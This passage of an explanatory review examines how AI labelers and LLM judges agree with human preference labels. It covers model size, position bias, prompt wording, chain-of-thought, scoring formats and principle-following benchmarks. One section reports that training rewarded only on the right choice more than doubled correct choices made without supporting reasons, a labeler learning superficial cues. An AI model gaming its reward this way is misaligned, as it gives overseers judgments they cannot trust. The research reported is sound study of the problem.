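| Llama 3.1 405B | 79.3% | 74.3% | 81.6% | 72.8% | 68.1% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4 | 76.1% | 73.8% | 79.1% | 72.9% | 73.7% | 55.6% |

The two smaller Llama models have no harmlessness results because their safety training led them to give too many invalid answers.

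With single scores, agreement grows fairly steadily. The table has 13 comparisons between a model and the next larger one in its family, counting Llama 3 and 3.1 as one family. Agreement rose in 12 of them and stayed level in the other, which was Gemma 2 on summaries. The size of the gain depends heavily on the task. Between Qwen2 7B and 72B, agreement rose by 12 points on harmlessness and 8 on summaries, but by only 1 on helpfulness. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the helpfulness gain could easily be chance.

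Agreement rose less consistently with labeler size in side-by-side comparisons, falling in three of the 13 cases: from Llama 8B to 70B on summaries, from Llama 70B to 405B on helpfulness, and from Mistral 7B to 8x7B on harmlessness, where it dropped by 12 points. He, Zhao and colleagues conclude that larger labelers clearly produce better labels with both methods. Their figures support this for single scores but only partly for comparisons.

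Position bias explains the first of the three drops. Llama 70B agreed with people on 93.8% of summary pairs when the summary they preferred came second, but on only 27.5% when it came first. It therefore picked the second summary 93.8% of the time in one order and 72.5% in the other, so it must have picked the second summary in both orders on at least 66% of the pairs. PaLM 2 XS repeated positions less often. The researchers made the effect of the bias worse by averaging agreement rates rather than probabilities. With that method, a pair where the model picks the same position twice always contributes one match and one miss, so the coin-flip assumption holds exactly and the averaging can't recover any weaker preference the model may have had. When Llama 70B scored the same summaries one at a time, it reached 73.7% agreement.

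Lee and colleagues found that position bias shrinks as the labeler grows, but the open models only partly confirm this. The gap between a labeler's agreement rates in the two presentation orders is a lower bound on the share of pairs for which it chose the same position both times. This gap was narrower for the larger model in all four families on helpfulness and in the three families with results on harmlessness. On summaries, it was wider for the larger model in all four families, rising from 9 to 27 percentage points for Qwen2, from 10 to 66 for Llama, from 6 to 20 for Mistral and from 22 to 25 for Gemma 2.

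The researchers attribute the bias to difficulty with long prompts. A comparison prompt contains two responses, and the second is closer to the final question. But summaries produced the strongest bias, even though they are only a sentence or two long and adding a second one hardly lengthens the prompt.

The wording of the prompt may also have lowered agreement in the harmlessness comparisons. GPT-4 agreed with people on 79.1% of pairs with single scores and 55.6% side by side, and Llama 3.1 405B fell from 81.6% to 60.3%. The comparison prompt told the labeler to choose the more harmful response but ended with "Preferred Response=". A labeler that followed the ending would name the less harmful response, and the researchers would record the opposite of its judgment. If the 405B model judged as well as it did with single scores but answered this way on a third of the pairs, its agreement would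 be about 60%. The paper doesn't test this explanation. If it is right, the side-by-side figures reflect the prompt's wording more than the labeler's ability.

Single scores also have a weakness, because two responses can receive the same score and the paper does not explain how it counts ties. Leaving them out would remove many of the hardest pairs. Qwen2 72B's advantage with single scores on summaries, 75.0% against 71.4%, would disappear if about 15% of its pairs had been left out as ties and were counted as random guesses instead.

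The harmlessness results also suggest that tied pairs were left out of the calculation. The 405B model reached 81.6% agreement, but the share of ties in *PERSONAJUDGE* implies a limit of about 78% for even a flawless labeler. The original annotators may have been indifferent less often, but leaving out ties explains the figure more easily. The increase in agreement with model size is therefore more trustworthy than the advantage of single scores over comparisons, though the increase could also change if larger models tie more or less often than small ones.

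### Yes-or-no questions about a response

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI narrowed the labeler's task much further in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They broke a safety policy into short statements about a response, such as that it contains an apology or criticizes the user's morals. The labeler, which they call a grader, reads a response along with instructions based on the policy, and answers yes or no to one statement. This directly tests whether a model can apply a written rule, although the grader doesn't compare responses and the researchers choose the statement rather than drawing it at random.

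The researchers labeled 518 responses themselves and tested graders of four sizes. From smallest to largest, the graders matched these labels 43.8%, 68.1%, 74.8% and 93.6% of the time. Training the three smaller models took roughly 0.001%, 0.1% and 0.5% of the compute used for the largest, so compute rose about 100, 5 and 200 times between sizes. Agreement rose by about 12, 10 and 8 points per tenfold increase in compute. By that measure, the gains slow gently, and the big rise at the last step reflects the large increase in compute rather than a sudden leap.

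Mu and colleagues tuned the graders' prompts by hand on the same 518 responses, which probably inflates the results somewhat. Their main experiments used the largest grader, so the prompts may also suit it better than the smaller ones.

The averages hide a tendency to favor one answer, much like position bias. The smallest grader's average of 43.8% is worse than guessing. On whether a response used threatening language, it matched only 2.9% of the labels, as it would if it always answered yes and 2.9% of the responses contained a threat. At that rate of threats, a grader that always answered no would match 97.1%, and the next grader matched 97.6%. Most of the improvement could therefore come from a change in the default answer, with little gain in recognizing threats. On some statements, a larger grader did worse. On whether the response states that it can't comply, agreement fell from 94.4%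 with the second-smallest grader to 29.1% with the next, but was 98.3% with the largest.

The researchers also combined the graders' answers with an ordinary reward model's score and checked how often a flawed response outranked an ideal one. For requests that the model should have fulfilled, this happened in 32.7% of comparisons with the smallest grader, then 17.3%, 5.4% and 1.5% with the largest. The responses in these pairs differ much more clearly in quality than two ordinary responses to the same prompt. A language model was instructed to write each one as either ideal or flawed in a specified way, and the researchers used their own graders to help check the results.

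The largest grader's 93.6% agreement is well above what any labeler reached on summaries or dialogues. This is probably partly because the same team wrote the statements and judged the responses by them, and whether a response contains an apology is seldom a matter of taste. With human labels like these, a labeler can improve further before human error limits its score.

### A comparison from moral dilemmas

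Averaging over many people is another way to reduce the noise in human judgments. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) compared 75 model configurations with the results of the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million human decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The models had 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, although the sizes of proprietary models are estimates. Each decided 5,000 or 10,000 dilemmas without a constitution.

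Takemoto did not count matches with individual people. The study measured how strongly each of nine factors, such as age or the number of lives at stake, swayed a model's choices. It then calculated the distance between the model's profile and the average human one. This distance was roughly proportional to the model's size raised to the power −0.10:

distance ∝ size^(−0.10)

A tenfold increase in size therefore reduces the distance by about 21%, and halving it takes about 1,000 times as many parameters. Size accounted for half of the variation between models. Models that reasoned at length were closer to the human profile, especially among the smaller ones. After accounting for size, newer models were no closer than older ones. However, 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so the study could hardly have detected slow progress.

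Some of the open models' results improved at a similar pace. Qwen2's disagreement with people on singly scored summaries fell from 32.7% to 25.0% with a tenfold increase in size, a reduction of 23%. Its disagreement on helpfulness fell by only 4%. However, a model's distance from an average over millions of decisions could in principle shrink almost to zero, because the average contains very little individual error, while agreement with one person's label reaches its ceiling much sooner.

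### Newer labelers and the ceiling

On summaries, the labelers described here still had room to improve. PaLM 2 L's 78.0% agreement is about 11 points below the ceiling of roughly 89% implied by how often humans agree on confident pairs. Llama 3.1 405B scored 79.3%. If its pairs included close calls, as those behind the human agreement figures of 73% to 77% do, its ceiling would be about 84% to 87%. These estimates are rough, but they don't suggest that human error had stopped agreement from rising.

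Agreement on helpfulness rose only slightly with model size. With single scores, Qwen2 7B agreed with people on 72.1% of pairs, and Llama 3.1 405B, with nearly 60 times as many parameters, agreed on 74.3%. The human labels may be too noisy for any model to match them much more often, or the larger models may apply a shared standard of helpfulness that differs from the annotators'. Collecting several human labels for each pair would help distinguish these explanations by showing how often people agree with one another.

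Training can also improve a labeler without making it larger. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to list the differences between two responses, write their own criteria for that pair instead of using principles supplied by people, and then choose. It tested them on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, using only pairs on which the annotators agreed. A baseline prompted to follow the same steps, without the training, matched the human choice on 68.2% of pairs, and the fully trained model matched it on 77.7%. That gain of 9.5 points is larger than the gain from Qwen2 7B to 72B on summaries. But some of the training data also came from HelpSteer3, which gave the trained model an advantage on this test that a prompted labeler wouldn't have.

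The same experiment gives a reason for caution about rising agreement. Chen and colleagues also recorded how often a model made the right choice without citing the differences that supported it, using reference reasons written by a large language model. After an initial round of training on examples, agreement was 74.5% and the rate of these unsupported correct choices was 10.8%. Further training that rewarded only the right choice raised agreement slightly, to 75.1%, but more than doubled the rate of unsupported correct choices, to 22.5%. A labeler can apparently learn to predict human choices from superficial cues without this showing in the agreement figure.

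Their results also partly test Bai and colleagues' forecast. On RewardBench, a standard set of pairs for testing reward models, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the better response 86.7% of the time, and the best conventional reward model in the comparison scored 90.4%. On RM-Bench, which includes pairs designed to mislead a judge that relies on style, GPT-4o scored 72.5% and the best conventional reward model scored 67.7%. A large prompted labeler was therefore competitive with trained reward models on both benchmarks, although Bai and colleagues had different reward models and a different test in mind.

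The three off-the-shelf judges in that comparison, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, date from 2024, and the labelers in the *Direct Advantage Regression* table are at least as old. All are several generations behind today's frontier models, so their scores can't establish how closely current labelers match human judgments or whether agreement has since leveled off.

A flat agreement curve would not settle the second question. Under the ceiling model, if human labels are right 85% of the time, a labeler that improves from 90% to 98% accuracy makes 80% fewer mistakes, but its agreement with those labels rises only from 78.0% to 83.6%. On a test with 1,000 pairs, much of any further improvement would be hard to distinguish from sampling error.

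## How the question is put to the labeler

A developer who cannot use a larger labeler can still change the prompt. The prompt can define "better" in a sentence or a page, include solved examples, ask for reasoning before the choice, or ask for a score for each response. Lee and colleagues tested most of these options on PaLM 2 L, using one fixed instruction per task rather than principles drawn from a list. The table shows the labeler's agreement with human labels.

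| Instruction | Chain of thought | Worked examples | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | no | 0 | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short | no | 1 | 76.0% | 67.1% | 71.7% |
| Short | no | 2 | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Short | yes | 0 | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed | no | 0 | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed | no | 1 | 76.2% | 67.6% | 71.5% |
| Detailed | no | 2 | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |
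| Detailed | no | 8 | 69.8% | – | – |
| Detailed | yes | 0 | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Detailed | yes | 1 | 77.4% | 67.4% | 69.9% |
| Detailed | yes | 2 | 76.8% | 67.4% | 69.2% |

The best prompt beat the plainest prompt by 1.9 points on summaries, 1.3 on helpfulness and 2.7 on harmlessness. The paper's text gives the last gain as 1.7 points, but the two figures in its table differ by 2.7. As with the 78% figure, picking the best of several prompts slightly inflates each gain.

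On summaries, labeler size mattered more than the prompt. Replacing PaLM 2 S with L raised agreement by 4.2 points, and replacing XS with L raised it by 15.3. On helpfulness, both effects were similarly small. The best prompt raised agreement by 1.3 points, and replacing Qwen2 7B with the roughly ten times larger 72B in *Direct Advantage Regression* raised it by 1.2. A bad prompt can cancel the benefit of a larger model. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed summary instruction lowered agreement by 7.6 points, more than the difference between S and L.

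### Longer instructions and worked examples

The detailed instruction raised agreement on summaries by 1.3 points when the labeler saw no examples and wrote no reasoning. On helpfulness and harmlessness, the changes were −0.2 and +0.7 points, small enough to be due to chance. Lee and colleagues suggest that summaries benefit more from detail because they are more complex to judge. The short dialogue instructions also named the quality to judge, while the short summary instruction did not.

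A worked example shows the labeler a text, two responses and the correct choice. On summaries and helpfulness, examples either lowered agreement or left it unchanged. To check whether they had picked a poor example, the researchers ran ten trials on summaries, each with a different example chosen at random. The best trial reached 76.1% agreement, the same as with no example. The prompts fit within the model's input limit, so cut-off text doesn't explain the decline. The researchers suggest that the model already understood these tasks and that the examples distracted it.

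Examples did help on harmlessness, possibly because of the prompt's wording. The labeler had to name the more harmful response, but the prompt ended with "Preferred Response=", the same mismatch that may have lowered the side-by-side results in *Direct Advantage Regression*. In one of the worked examples, a user asks how to embezzle money, and the response that explains how is marked as "preferred". This shows the labeler which response to name. Some of the 2.7-point gain may therefore come from the labeler understanding the question better rather than recognizing harm better. Lee and colleagues did not test this.

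These results apply to labelers that already follow instructions, such as the instruction-tuned PaLM 2. The pretrained labeler in Constitutional AI needed examples of the task format more than such labelers do.

### Reasoning before the choice

Lee and colleagues obtained a chain of thought in two steps. They first replaced the end of the prompt with a request to explain which response was better, and the labeler wrote up to 512 tokens of reasoning. They then added this reasoning to the original prompt, restored the usual ending, and still derived the label from the probabilities of "1" and "2".

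With the short instruction and no examples, reasoning raised agreement by 1.4 points on summaries, 1.3 on helpfulness and 1.2 on harmlessness. With the detailed instruction, the gains shrank to 0.6, 0.2 and zero. Reasoning and detailed instructions may partly have the same effect, since both direct the labeler's attention to particular qualities. The request for reasoning can also introduce criteria, as it did in the helpfulness task by telling the labeler to discuss how helpful and honest each response was. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, likewise found that reasoning added very little when the evaluation criteria were clear.

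Reasoning can also mislead the labeler. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, PaLM 2 criticized a summary for including the claim that the author's girlfriend had graduated from college, although the summary mentioned her "lack of college graduation". Such an error can influence the choice once it is in the prompt. On harmlessness, adding reasoning to the detailed prompt with two examples lowered agreement from 71.6% to 69.2%.

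In Bai and colleagues' test on 438 comparisons, reasoning helped larger labelers most, though the paper does not specify the principle used. Wang, Zhang and Choi found a different pattern when they gave four models one fixed prompt for comparing responses (*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, 2025). On RewardBench, reasoning raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 68.6% to 74.2% but lowered that of the much stronger GPT-4o from 90.5% to 88.6%. On MT-Bench, a set of responses to multi-turn questions, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 85.9% to 87.3%.

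The two findings are compatible if very weak models reason too poorly to benefit from writing out their reasoning and very strong ones can often choose correctly without it. Parameter counts from 2022 and 2024 don't reliably show where a model falls in that range. The effect also depends on the task, as the reversal between GPT-4o's two benchmarks shows, so labeler size alone doesn't predict whether reasoning will help.

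### Averaging several chains of thought

A model can write different reasoning each time from the same prompt, and the temperature setting controls how much it varies. At zero, the model always picks the most probable next token, and at higher settings it picks less probable ones more often. Researchers can sample several chains of thought and average the label probabilities that follow them, a method known as self-consistency.

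If five samples give response A probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.99, 0.03 and 0.96, their average is 0.79, so the label favors A despite one bad sample. Averaging also makes the label less extreme when the samples disagree.

Bai and colleagues reported a small additional gain in accuracy from averaging five samples. On summaries, Lee and colleagues found that averaging lowered agreement at every temperature they tried:

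| Samples | Temperature | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 78.0% |
| 16 | 0.3 | 76.2% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 75.1% |
| 16 | 0.7 | 74.0% |
| 16 | 1.0 | 72.8% |

All four averages are lower than the 77.4% that PaLM 2 L reached with the same detailed instruction and no reasoning at all.

The choice of baseline may explain part of the conflict. Lee and colleagues changed the temperature and the number of samples together, and they did not report the result for a single sample at a higher temperature. Averaging 16 samples could do better than one random sample at temperature 1.0 and still do worse than the single most probable chain of thought. Bai and colleagues do not give the temperature for their test. If they sampled their single chain of thought at random, they compared averaging with a weaker baseline than Lee and colleagues did.

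The tasks and models also differed. Many of Bai and colleagues' pairs tested subtle harms, and an extra sample might mention a danger that the others omitted. Judging a summary more often means weighing several modest strengths and weaknesses. Bai and colleagues' labeler with reasoning was trained with RLHF to be helpful, while PaLM 2 had instruction tuning but no RLHF. The prompts may have mattered too. In the labeling stage of Constitutional AI, the prompt included handwritten examples of reasoning, which could keep random samples reliable, but Lee and colleagues' best prompt had none. One point on a test of 438 questions is about four questions, so a small gain there could be due to chance.

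None of this explains why Lee and colleagues found that 16 samples did no better than four, with results within 0.4 points of each other. If each sample independently had a 65% chance of leading to the human's choice on every pair, a majority of four, with ties broken at random, would match the human on 72% of pairs, and a majority of 16 on 89%. The near-identical results mean the samples for a given pair mostly led to the same choice, so averaging more of them could not correct a wrong answer.

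Lee and colleagues suspect that higher temperatures produced worse reasoning. In one example at temperature 1.0, the model attributed a diagnosis to the wrong summary. Random slips like this should differ between samples and partly cancel out, so the errors must have had something in common. The researchers found no pattern when they read the reasoning. Position bias is one possible cause, since Wang and colleagues found that reasoning made severe position bias more common, but nobody has shown that it caused this decline.

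Randomness did not always hurt in other studies. Yamauchi and colleagues found that sampled judgments matched human preferences better than deterministic ones. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had two models score responses without extended reasoning, and agreement with people changed little across temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0. The loss in Lee and colleagues' experiment had to come from randomness in the reasoning, because they read the final choice from probabilities instead of sampling it.

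### Scoring responses one at a time

Scoring each response separately avoids position bias but gives the labeler nothing to compare the response with. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, single scores usually did better than side-by-side choices, although the prompt's wording and the handling of ties make that result less certain. Wang and colleagues ran a cleaner test, in which they counted a tie as half a correct answer and averaged the probabilities from both orders for side-by-side choices. The table shows their accuracy on RewardBench.

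| Labeler | Single scores, no reasoning | Single scores, with reasoning | Side by side, no reasoning | Side by side, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 87.4% | 90.5% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 72.7% | 68.6% | 74.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 72.1% | 63.8% | 59.1% | 63.9% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 75.2% | 64.6% | 48.8% | 69.7% |

GPT-4o did best when it saw both responses at once, and the three small models did best when they scored responses one at a time without reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing responses takes a more capable model. The format can therefore change how much a larger labeler appears to help. Without reasoning, GPT-4o led Llama 3.1 8B by 22 points when they compared two responses, but by only 9 points when they scored each response separately.

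Results also depend on how researchers turn the model's output into a score. Suppose a labeler gives response A a 60% chance of scoring 7 and a 40% chance of scoring 8, and gives response B a 70% chance of scoring 7 and a 30% chance of scoring 6. The most likely score is 7 for both, so they tie, but A has the higher average, 7.4 to 6.7. On a scale from 1 to 9, the most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama. Comparing average scores on those pairs gave accuracies of 72% for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. Lee and colleagues also used the average when they had PaLM 2 score responses from 1 to 10.

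The average also helps explain why reasoning hurt single scoring. After writing an argument, a model usually puts nearly all its probability on one score, so using the average is little better than using the most likely score. Removing the reasoning raised Llama's accuracy by 6.6 points when Wang and colleagues used the average, but by only 2.6 when they used the most likely score.

A finer scale did not help much when scores were averaged. Moving from 9 possible scores to 99 left Llama's accuracy on RewardBench at 79.3% and lowered GPT-4o's from 88.0% to 86.7%. In side-by-side comparisons, adding a tie option or degrees of preference to the two basic choices lowered Llama's accuracy, though no pair in these benchmarks has a tie as the correct answer.

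Li and colleagues had twelve graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items on three scales, 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with fractions allowed. They measured agreement between the average human and model scores using the intraclass correlation, which equals 1 when two sets of scores match exactly. It was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

The result is weak evidence for using a 0–5 scale to produce comparison labels. The ranking of the scales varied by task, and the 0–10 scale did best on MT-Bench. The students also changed scales, so they may account for some of the difference. More importantly, the intraclass correlation penalizes a model for scoring every response half a point too high, even though this error would not change its comparison labels.

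The meaning of the numbers on a rating scale can matter more than how many there are. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, asked ten recent models to rate the toxicity of sentences on four scales. On the scale from −3 to 3, the models overrated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points after conversion to a 1–7 scale. The researchers suspect that models treated 0 as "neutral" rather than as the intended midpoint between the least and most toxic. Longer prompts that explained the scores reduced the error.

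### Labelers trained to reason

Many current models are trained to reason before they answer, so the prompt doesn't need to ask them to. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) measured the benefit with Qwen 3, a family of open models that can run with this "thinking" mode on or off. With a basic prompt that contained no written criterion, thinking raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy across RewardBench's four categories from 79.1% to 89.7%. With thinking off, seven worked examples raised accuracy to 83.6% and a written rubric raised it to 84.0%. Thinking used 1.8 times as much computation as the basic prompt alone, while the seven examples used about eight times as much.

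Turning thinking on helped about as much as using a larger model. The 1.7-billion-parameter version reached 77.9% with thinking on, close to the 4-billion version's 79.1% with it off. But much of the improvement came from the reasoning category, where answers are often checkable. The 4-billion model's accuracy rose from 77.1% to 96.1% in that category, compared with a rise of one point on ordinary chat. A developer may therefore see smaller gains on matters of taste.

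Safety was the exception. A rubric that described what a good refusal contains and penalized unnecessary refusals raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 84.2% to 95.3%, while thinking raised it only to 87.7%. The rubric also worked much better than thinking for the 1.7-billion model. But it lowered the 0.6-billion model's accuracy from 47.8% to 44.0%, so a labeler apparently needs some minimum ability before detailed criteria help. Jayarao and colleagues did not report results for rubrics or examples with thinking on, so it is unclear whether combining them would improve accuracy further.

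Vaugrante and Hagendorff varied the prompts of reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, but the models rated single items instead of comparing them. The longest prompt, which combined detailed instructions, examples and a step-by-step procedure, made almost no difference to sentiment ratings. For toxicity, it raised Krippendorff's alpha between the models and the average human rating from 0.910 to 0.941, mostly by correcting the problem with the −3 to 3 scale.

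The ten models also judged whether 600 answers to difficult questions were correct, given the correct answer to each question. They were 96.5% accurate on average, and neither a longer prompt nor more reasoning effort changed that much. But accepting wrong answers accounted for 81.3% of their errors with the shortest prompt and only 52.4% with the longest. Most of the reference labels came from the models' own majority verdicts, so the accuracy figure is less reliable than this shift towards stricter judgments. Such a shift could change what a reward model learns even if agreement stays the same.

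Clearer criteria may also increase agreement among labeling models without increasing their agreement with people. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models, including Claude Opus 5.5, score news summaries against a fixed rubric. They identified the clauses the models disagreed on most and had Opus rewrite them, without consulting any human labels. With the rewritten clauses, Krippendorff's alpha among the five models rose by 0.069, but the models' rank correlation with expert ratings barely changed (−0.007, 95% interval −0.037 to 0.021).

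Who writes the criteria also seems to matter. *RIGHTDIFF* showed that a model can learn to write useful criteria for each pair. But *RubricBench* (2026) found that models judged responses less accurately with their own rubrics than with rubrics written by people, and using more computation when answering did not close the gap. A human-written rubric may help partly because it already contains some of the human's judgment about what matters in that prompt.

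### Reading a preference from inside the labeler

A labeler may also contain information about which response is better that its answer does not reflect. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, recorded the activations, or internal numerical values, of 50 open models while the models compared responses. Without changing the models, they trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict the human label from those activations.

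The largest improvement came on LLMBar, a benchmark designed so that the worse response often looks better. The models' own choices, averaged over both response orders, matched the human labels 45.6% of the time, and the probe matched them 84.6% of the time. Length alone predicted the correct answer on 80% of these pairs, so much of the gain came from superficial cues. The probe still reached 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, so the models contained some relevant information that their answers did not reflect.

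On MT-Bench, the probe raised agreement from 69.7% to 75.6%. People agreed with each other on 64.6% of those comparisons, which implies a ceiling of about 77% under the simple error model. The probe nearly reached that ceiling, but it was trained on human labels and may have learned some of the annotators' shared mistakes.

The probe also differs from a prompt change because it needs human labels. A probe trained on other models improved agreement on LLMBar by 8 points without any human labels for the new model's judgments, but it slightly lowered agreement on two other benchmarks. With 256 human labels, an ordinary probe beat a majority vote over five sampled answers by at least 17 points on the two benchmarks with the strongest surface cues, but it had almost no advantage on two benchmarks with weaker cues.

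Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, the source of Lee and colleagues' dialogue pairs, had the weakest length cue of the eight benchmarks. On these dialogues, the models' choices, averaged over both response orders, agreed with people 58.2% of the time, and the probe agreed 55.5% of the time. Some of the 50 models had fewer than a billion parameters, which helps explain the low agreement, but the probe found no hidden preference signal that would raise it.

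## Following the principle and matching people

A better prompt can make a labeler agree with people more often only if both are answering the same question. A labeler given a principle has to pick the response that better satisfies it, and its fidelity is the share of comparisons on which it does so. Agreement is still the share on which it picks the response that people preferred. When a principle favors the response that people rejected, picking that response raises fidelity but lowers agreement.

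In an invented example, a user wants to lose ten pounds before a wedding next week. Response (A) politely recommends a week without food and a course of water pills. Response (B) warns against crash diets and describes a modest plan, but adds that women always panic about their weight before weddings. The labeler draws the principle from Anthropic's list about toxicity, racism, sexism and social bias, and picks (A) as less harmful by that standard. A human annotator asked which response is more harmful names (A), because its advice could put someone in the hospital, so the human label favors (B). The labeler applied its principle correctly, but the comparison lowers its agreement with human labels. Its agreement would have risen if it had ignored the principle and picked (B).

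Suppose a labeler has fidelity f, and the response that better satisfies the principle is also the one people preferred on a share c of the pairs. If the labeler is equally likely to slip whether or not the principle and the people coincide, then

agreement = fc + (1 − f)(1 − c)

This has the same form as the formula behind the agreement ceiling, and a labeler with perfect fidelity scores c. When c is 75%, raising fidelity from 80% to 95% raises agreement from 65% to 72.5%. When c is 40%, the same improvement lowers agreement from 44% to 41%. So under some principles, a larger labeler could agree with people less often because it follows instructions better.

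### Agreement under 16 principles

In Constitutional AI, each of the 16 principles has the same chance of landing on any pair. Apart from sampling error, overall agreement is therefore the average of the rates the labeler would reach if it applied each principle to every pair:

overall agreement = (A₁ + A₂ + … + A₁₆) / 16

Overall agreement is 74% if all sixteen principles give 74%, but also if twelve give 80% and four give 56%. In the first case, the developer should look at the labeler or the human labels, and in the second, at the four weak principles. A developer can't tell from the overall figure which case applies.

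The average can also understate how well the labels together predict human preferences. Suppose that on every pair, ten of the 16 principles favor the response people chose. Labeling each pair with one randomly drawn principle would then give 62.5% agreement on average, but a majority vote of all 16 would match the human label every time. A reward model trained on many similar pairs labeled under different principles may end up closer to the majority vote than to the individual labels.

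Bai and colleagues print all 16 principles but don't report agreement with human judgments for any single one. Their closest test was in the supervised stage, which used a different list of principles. The number of principles had no significant effect on how harmless the revised answers were, as rated by a reward model trained on human preferences. The later tests of principle-following described below use other principles, so they don't show agreement for each of these 16 either.

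Measuring them would cost at most about $70 at the price Lambert gives for AI comparisons, since applying all 16 principles to the 438 comparisons that Bai and colleagues used takes 7,008 labels. Drawing one principle per pair would save most of that money but leave only about 27 pairs for each principle. At 80% agreement, the standard error of each principle's agreement rate would then be nearly 8 percentage points.

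### Benchmarks for following a principle

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), a team at NVIDIA, built a test of fidelity called PrincipleBench in *RLBFF*. They are not the group that compared single scores with side-by-side choices. The NVIDIA team started from annotators' yes-or-no answers about individual responses, such as whether a response contained incorrect information, repeated itself or left out something important. They kept an answer only if all three annotators agreed on it, and kept a pair of responses only if one satisfied the principle and the other did not. This left 487 pairs with very reliable labels. Each pair comes with the one principle on which its responses differ, so the principle is not chosen at random.

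The best model on PrincipleBench, a 70-billion-parameter reward model trained to judge whether a response satisfies a stated principle, scored 91.6%. A conventional reward model trained on the same prompts and responses, but with no principle as input, scored 89.5%, a difference of about ten pairs. People nearly always want responses to be accurate, relevant and free of repetition, so a model can do very well on the benchmark by picking the generally better response. The benchmark is therefore a weak test of what a labeler does when its principle conflicts with what people generally prefer.

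The same team's best reasoning reward model scored 83.8% on this test, below all four of the models that gave a score directly. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suspect that reasoning models, which developers train heavily on math and code, judge answers mainly on correctness and give less weight to qualities such as clarity. The reasoning model was also smaller, at 32 billion parameters, and came from a different family, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

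RABench uses principles that differ more from general quality. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 principles about the content, structure, tone, logic and style of a response, and reserved 50 for RABench. One is a preference for clear, concise language without jargon. Ten language models answered prompts while trying to follow a given principle. Four models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then ranked the answers by how well they followed it, and an algorithm extracted the longest ordering that enough of the four supported. Two people checked each ordering, and the researchers kept the 1,002 that both accepted, which contain 31,806 pairs.

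The principle matters much more on RABench. Yu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model that ordered 81.9% of the pairs correctly, while a version they trained and tested without the principles scored only 67.4%. More capable models also did much better. GPT-4.1 scored 82.5%, and GPT-4.1 Nano, a much smaller version, scored 64.3%. Training can make up for much of that difference, since it raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 71.3% to 81.9%.

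GPT-4.1 helped produce the reference rankings, which may inflate its score, although Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same advantage and reached only 72.8%. More generally, people could only accept or reject what the four models proposed. If the models all interpret a principle in a way that people find plausible but would not have come up with themselves, RABench counts that interpretation as correct.

### Do people follow written rules better than models?

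Berlin and Swanda (2026), researchers at Cisco, gave people and models the same rules in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. They write a long document for each category of harmful content. They call it a constitution, but it is a rulebook for one yes-or-no question rather than a list of principles to draw from. The one for harassment has more than 300 lines, with decision steps, exceptions and worked examples. Three human annotators and three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) judged whether the user in each of 392 conversations intended harm of the given kind. The table shows how often each group of three was not unanimous.

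| Category | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Non-violent crime | 30.1% | 8.4% |
| Hate speech | 2.3% | 1.4% |

The models' advantage is about two conversations on harassment and four on hate speech. It is large only on non-violent crime, a broad category that ranges from copyright infringement to drug manufacturing.

Three models can agree because they all misread a rule the same way, so their agreement does not show that they followed it correctly. Berlin and Swanda therefore examined all 91 cases in which most of the people disagreed with most of the models. Annotators often filed a conversation under a neighboring category, such as financial harm, and then failed to mark it as non-violent crime. They also flagged content that looked harmful, such as death threats with no identifiable target, without working through the decision steps. Berlin and Swanda concluded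 that models follow a detailed specification more faithfully than annotators do.

That conclusion fits the evidence, but it rests on the researchers' own audit, and the task suited the models, which judged one category at a time while the annotators had to keep several long documents apart. Annotators who also worked one category at a time might close much of the gap on non-violent crime. The labels are also yes-or-no judgments, and choosing which of two responses better satisfies a rule could be easier or harder.

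A second experiment measured how closely other models' labels matched those of Claude Opus 4.6 on real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.4 disagreed with Opus about the user's intent on 24.1 conversations per thousand when given a one-paragraph definition of harassment, and on 1.0 when given the full rulebook. GPT-5.4 Mini improved about as much, from 22.9 to 0.4, but GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of the three, fell only from 40.4 to 5.9. When Nano and Opus disagreed about whether a conversation was harmful at all, Nano flagged it 93% of the time, because it reacted to harmful words and skipped the exceptions that followed. Every rate is low because nearly all of these conversations are harmless, but the models still differ clearly. The difference resembles Jayarao and colleagues' finding that a detailed rubric made their smallest labeler less accurate.

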